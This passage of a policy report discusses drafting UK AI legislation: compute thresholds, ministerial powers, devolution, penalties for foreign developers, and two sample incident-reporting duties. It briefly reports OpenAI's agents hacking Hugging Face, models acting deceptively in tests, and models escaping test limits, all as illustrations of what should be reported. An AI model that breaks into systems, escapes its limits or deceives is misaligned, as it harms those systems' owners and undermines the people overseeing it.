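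A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it can exempt models that are still dangerous. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the best model in January can break into a hospital's network, a free model may be able to do so by August, even if it is too small to meet the threshold. The most sensible test for a narrow bill is probably a compute threshold, so that most developers know whether they are covered, plus a power to designate smaller models that tests show are dangerous.

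### Powers for ministers

The Tony Blair Institute wanted thresholds kept out of the Act, because ministers can usually change regulations within months.

If the Act does contain the figure, the drafter can give ministers a Henry VIII power, which lets them amend or repeal an Act by regulations. The name refers to a 1539 law that gave the king's proclamations the force of statute. Such a power can be as narrow as replacing one number with another, but Lord Holmes's bill has much broader ones, including a power to rewrite the principles that the AI Authority must consider.

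The House of Lords has a committee that examines every delegated power in a bill. According to *Handling a Bill in Parliament*, the committee presumes that both Houses should have to approve regulations made under a Henry VIII power, and expects departments to justify anything less. Part of Lord Holmes's bill falls short of this, because the text from UK Parliament would let ministers rewrite the duties of a company's AI officer, and words that the bill adds to the Companies Act 2006, unless either House objected.

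Lords committees have also criticized skeleton bills, "in which broad delegated powers are sought in lieu of policy detail". They object too to "disguised legislation", where documents such as codes of practice contain what are really legal rules. The human rights committee's proposal, with principles in the Act and details in codes, would have to avoid both. A narrow bill has fewer details to postpone, but one that only told developers to "keep catastrophic risk low" would still be a skeleton bill.

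Approval by both Houses is a weak safeguard, since MPs last voted down a set of regulations in 1979. Limits in the Act are stronger. A narrow bill could require ministers to publish AISI's advice before changing the compute threshold, and bar them from adding new duties. A broad bill could list the decisions it covers and let ministers add to the list but not remove anything. This would reassure people who fear that a later government will quietly weaken the law, but worry businesses whose decisions might be added.

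Ministers may also leave a power unused. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to update the compute threshold "when necessary". By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change. A British Act could require ministers to publish a decision every year, with reasons, even if they decide to change nothing.

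### Other regulators and other governments

The government's 2024 consultation response includes an invented case in which an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that discriminates against a well-qualified candidate, Ms Smith. A broad bill with a new regulator would complicate this case, because the EHRC could investigate the discrimination, the ICO the use of Ms Smith's data, and the new regulator the tool. To avoid duplicate investigations, the drafter would have to choose a lead regulator, let the others share evidence with it, and prevent more than one of them from fining the firm for the same conduct. Under a narrow bill, the frontier regulator would rarely deal with a case like this, although its work would still overlap with Ofcom's on chatbots.

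Devolution also causes more trouble for a broad bill than for a narrow one. By convention, Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the devolved legislature's consent. National security, data protection and product safety are mostly matters for Westminster, so a bill about catastrophic risks might need little consent. Health, schools and housing are mostly devolved, so rules for software that marks Scottish exams would need the Scottish Parliament's agreement. The courts can't enforce the convention, but ignoring it would add a constitutional dispute to the debate about AI.

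Lord Holmes's bill would require ministers to lay regulations before the devolved legislatures, but not to get their approval. A broad bill would be easier to pass if parts of it applied only to England, but a patient in Carlisle would then have rights that a patient in Glasgow lacked.

### Reaching companies abroad

British courts presume that an Act does not apply abroad unless it says so. New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A British Act that used the same wording for the UK would not cover a model that a Californian company was still testing in the United States, as OpenAI was in July.

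The drafter could attach the duty to the company instead of the model. Any developer that supplied AI in the UK would then have to report incidents anywhere in the world involving any of its frontier models. The American government might object, but the risk of losing British customers would give the company some reason to comply.

The penalties in a bill have to be large enough to matter to developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, about every 13 minutes. The EU can fine developers 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million and restrict access to its market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act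 enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

A large fine is also useless if nobody can collect it. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 under the Online Safety Act. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in the United States. A frontier bill should therefore require foreign developers to appoint a representative in Britain, and let a court stop their sales here if they ignore a fine. The Tony Blair Institute suggested excluding developers from government contracts as another sanction.

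Fines on deployers are easier to collect because most deployers are in Britain. But fining a council for mistakes in its benefits software takes money from the residents it has already let down, so a published reprimand and an order to fix the software would make more sense.

The penalty clause also has to cover everyone who has the duty. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty that Morrison Foerster (2025) describes applies only to large ones. A developer with $400 million in revenue could fail to report without facing that penalty.

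### Start dates, reviews and expiry

British Acts normally come into force at least two months after they become law. Lord Holmes's bill would take effect on the day it passed, but the early date would have little effect in practice because companies would have no new duties until ministers made regulations.

Incident reporting can start soon because it needs only a form and someone to read it. Testing duties have to wait until a regulator has staff, and approval of high-risk systems has to wait for standards, as the EU discovered. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU's postponement only gave more time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. A British drafter could phase in a broad bill by size of organisation, starting with government departments and large employers, but a delay will not help if a duty is badly designed.

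When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Those are good tests for a British threshold too.

An expiry clause goes further by ending a provision unless Parliament renews it. The Coronavirus Act 2020 gave most of its temporary powers a two-year life and let MPs vote on them every six months. An expiry clause would suit an emergency power to shut down data centres, but not incident reporting, which becomes more useful as records build up. It would also give companies a fixed date around which to plan their lobbying.

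### One duty, drafted twice

The table shows two invented versions of a duty to report serious incidents. The narrow draft takes its 24-hour and 15-day limits from California. It takes its 72-hour limit from New York, as described in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

| | Narrow bill | Broad bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and supplies AI in the UK | Those companies, plus any organization in the UK that supplies or uses software for decisions about jobs, benefits, credit, housing, health, education or policing |
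| What counts | A model enters a computer system without permission, gets outside the limits of its test or task, or gives serious help with a weapon or cyberattack; or someone steals the model | All of that, plus a death or serious injury, or 100 or more people wrongly refused or denied something, whether or not the software worked as intended |
| To whom | The frontier regulator, with a copy to AISI | One website, which sends each report to the right regulator |
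| How soon | 24 hours if lives are in danger, otherwise 72 hours; full report within 15 days | The same for frontier incidents; 72 hours for other deaths and serious injuries; 30 days for wrong decisions |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or £15 million, whichever is higher | The same for frontier developers; £100,000 for other companies, after a warning; a published reprimand for public bodies |
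| Bodies covered (estimate) | About 12 | About 36,000 |

Both numbers are rough estimates. Twelve developers made the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. Training compute for the leading models grows about fourfold a year, or eightfold in eighteen months. Developers that had just passed 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 would therefore be close to 10^26 now if they had kept pace. Some have not kept pace, and new developers have appeared, so the true figure could be from 8 to 20.

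The broad estimate starts with the roughly 1.4 million British businesses that have employees. If a quarter of them use AI and a tenth of those use it for the listed decisions, that makes 35,000 businesses. Councils, health bodies, police forces and government departments add perhaps 1,000. Either assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and schools would add thousands more, so the range is about 10,000 to 100,000. If the duty covered every business that, in Lord Holmes's phrase, "develops, deploys or uses AI", the estimate would rise to at least 350,000.

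Either draft would have covered OpenAI's agents when they hacked Hugging Face, because neither requires anyone to have been hurt. The wording about a model's limits needs care because developers constantly provoke models into deceptive behaviour inside closed tests. A duty to report every case would give the regulator more reports than it could handle, so the drafts count a model only when it gets out of the test.

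The broad draft would also require a report from the council whose fraud model wrongly stopped 750 people's payments. The model had no fault in the usual sense, and its designers may have expected most of its flags to be wrong, but the draft applies "whether or not the software worked as intended". If the council has to file the same report every year, though, the reports are really a way to collect error rates, and a duty to publish those rates would be a better one.

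If each of the 36,000 bodies reported once in ten years, regulators would receive 3,600 reports a year, or about 14 every working day. Twelve developers each reporting monthly would send 144 a year. A small team could read all 144 closely, while most of the broad bill's reports would probably be used only as statistics. Those would still be useful, since Britain has almost no statistics on wrongful decisions.

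Either draft could also copy two features of SB 53. The law lets members of the public report incidents, which would help when a company stays silent. It also allows California to let a developer satisfy the state's reporting rules by meeting equivalent federal ones. Britain could similarly accept a copy of a report that a company had already sent to New York or the EU, if it arrived in time.

### Disagreements that wording can hide

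Good drafting can fix many of the faults in existing AI laws. A drafter can make incidents reportable even if no one has been hurt yet, match the penalty to the duty, and prevent two regulators from punishing the same mistake. Supporters of broad and narrow bills don't have to agree on how much the law should cover to make these changes.

A drafter can also write a clause that supporters and opponents of a broad law both accept because they expect different things from it. For example, a bill on frontier AI might let ministers "extend this Act to other AI systems by regulations". Supporters could vote for the clause because they expect ministers to use it, and opponents because they expect that no minister will. The bill would pass more easily, but Parliament would not have decided whether people who are refused a benefit should have new rights.

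Words such as "appropriate", "serious" and "proportionate" can leave disputes for regulators and judges to settle. A law that bans "inappropriate" profiling, for example, makes them choose between the police force that wants to use a system and the people the system would profile. Sometimes that is reasonable, because nobody can foresee every case. But if MPs already know they disagree about live facial recognition, the bill should name it so that they can vote on it.

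In a narrow bill, the power to stop a model is the clearest example of a disagreement that drafting cannot settle. The drafter can give the power to a court or a minister, set a deadline and allow an appeal. But ministers who fear losing access to American models will not want to use the power, however well the clause is written, and people who think the next model could be catastrophic will not accept a power that ministers never intend to use.
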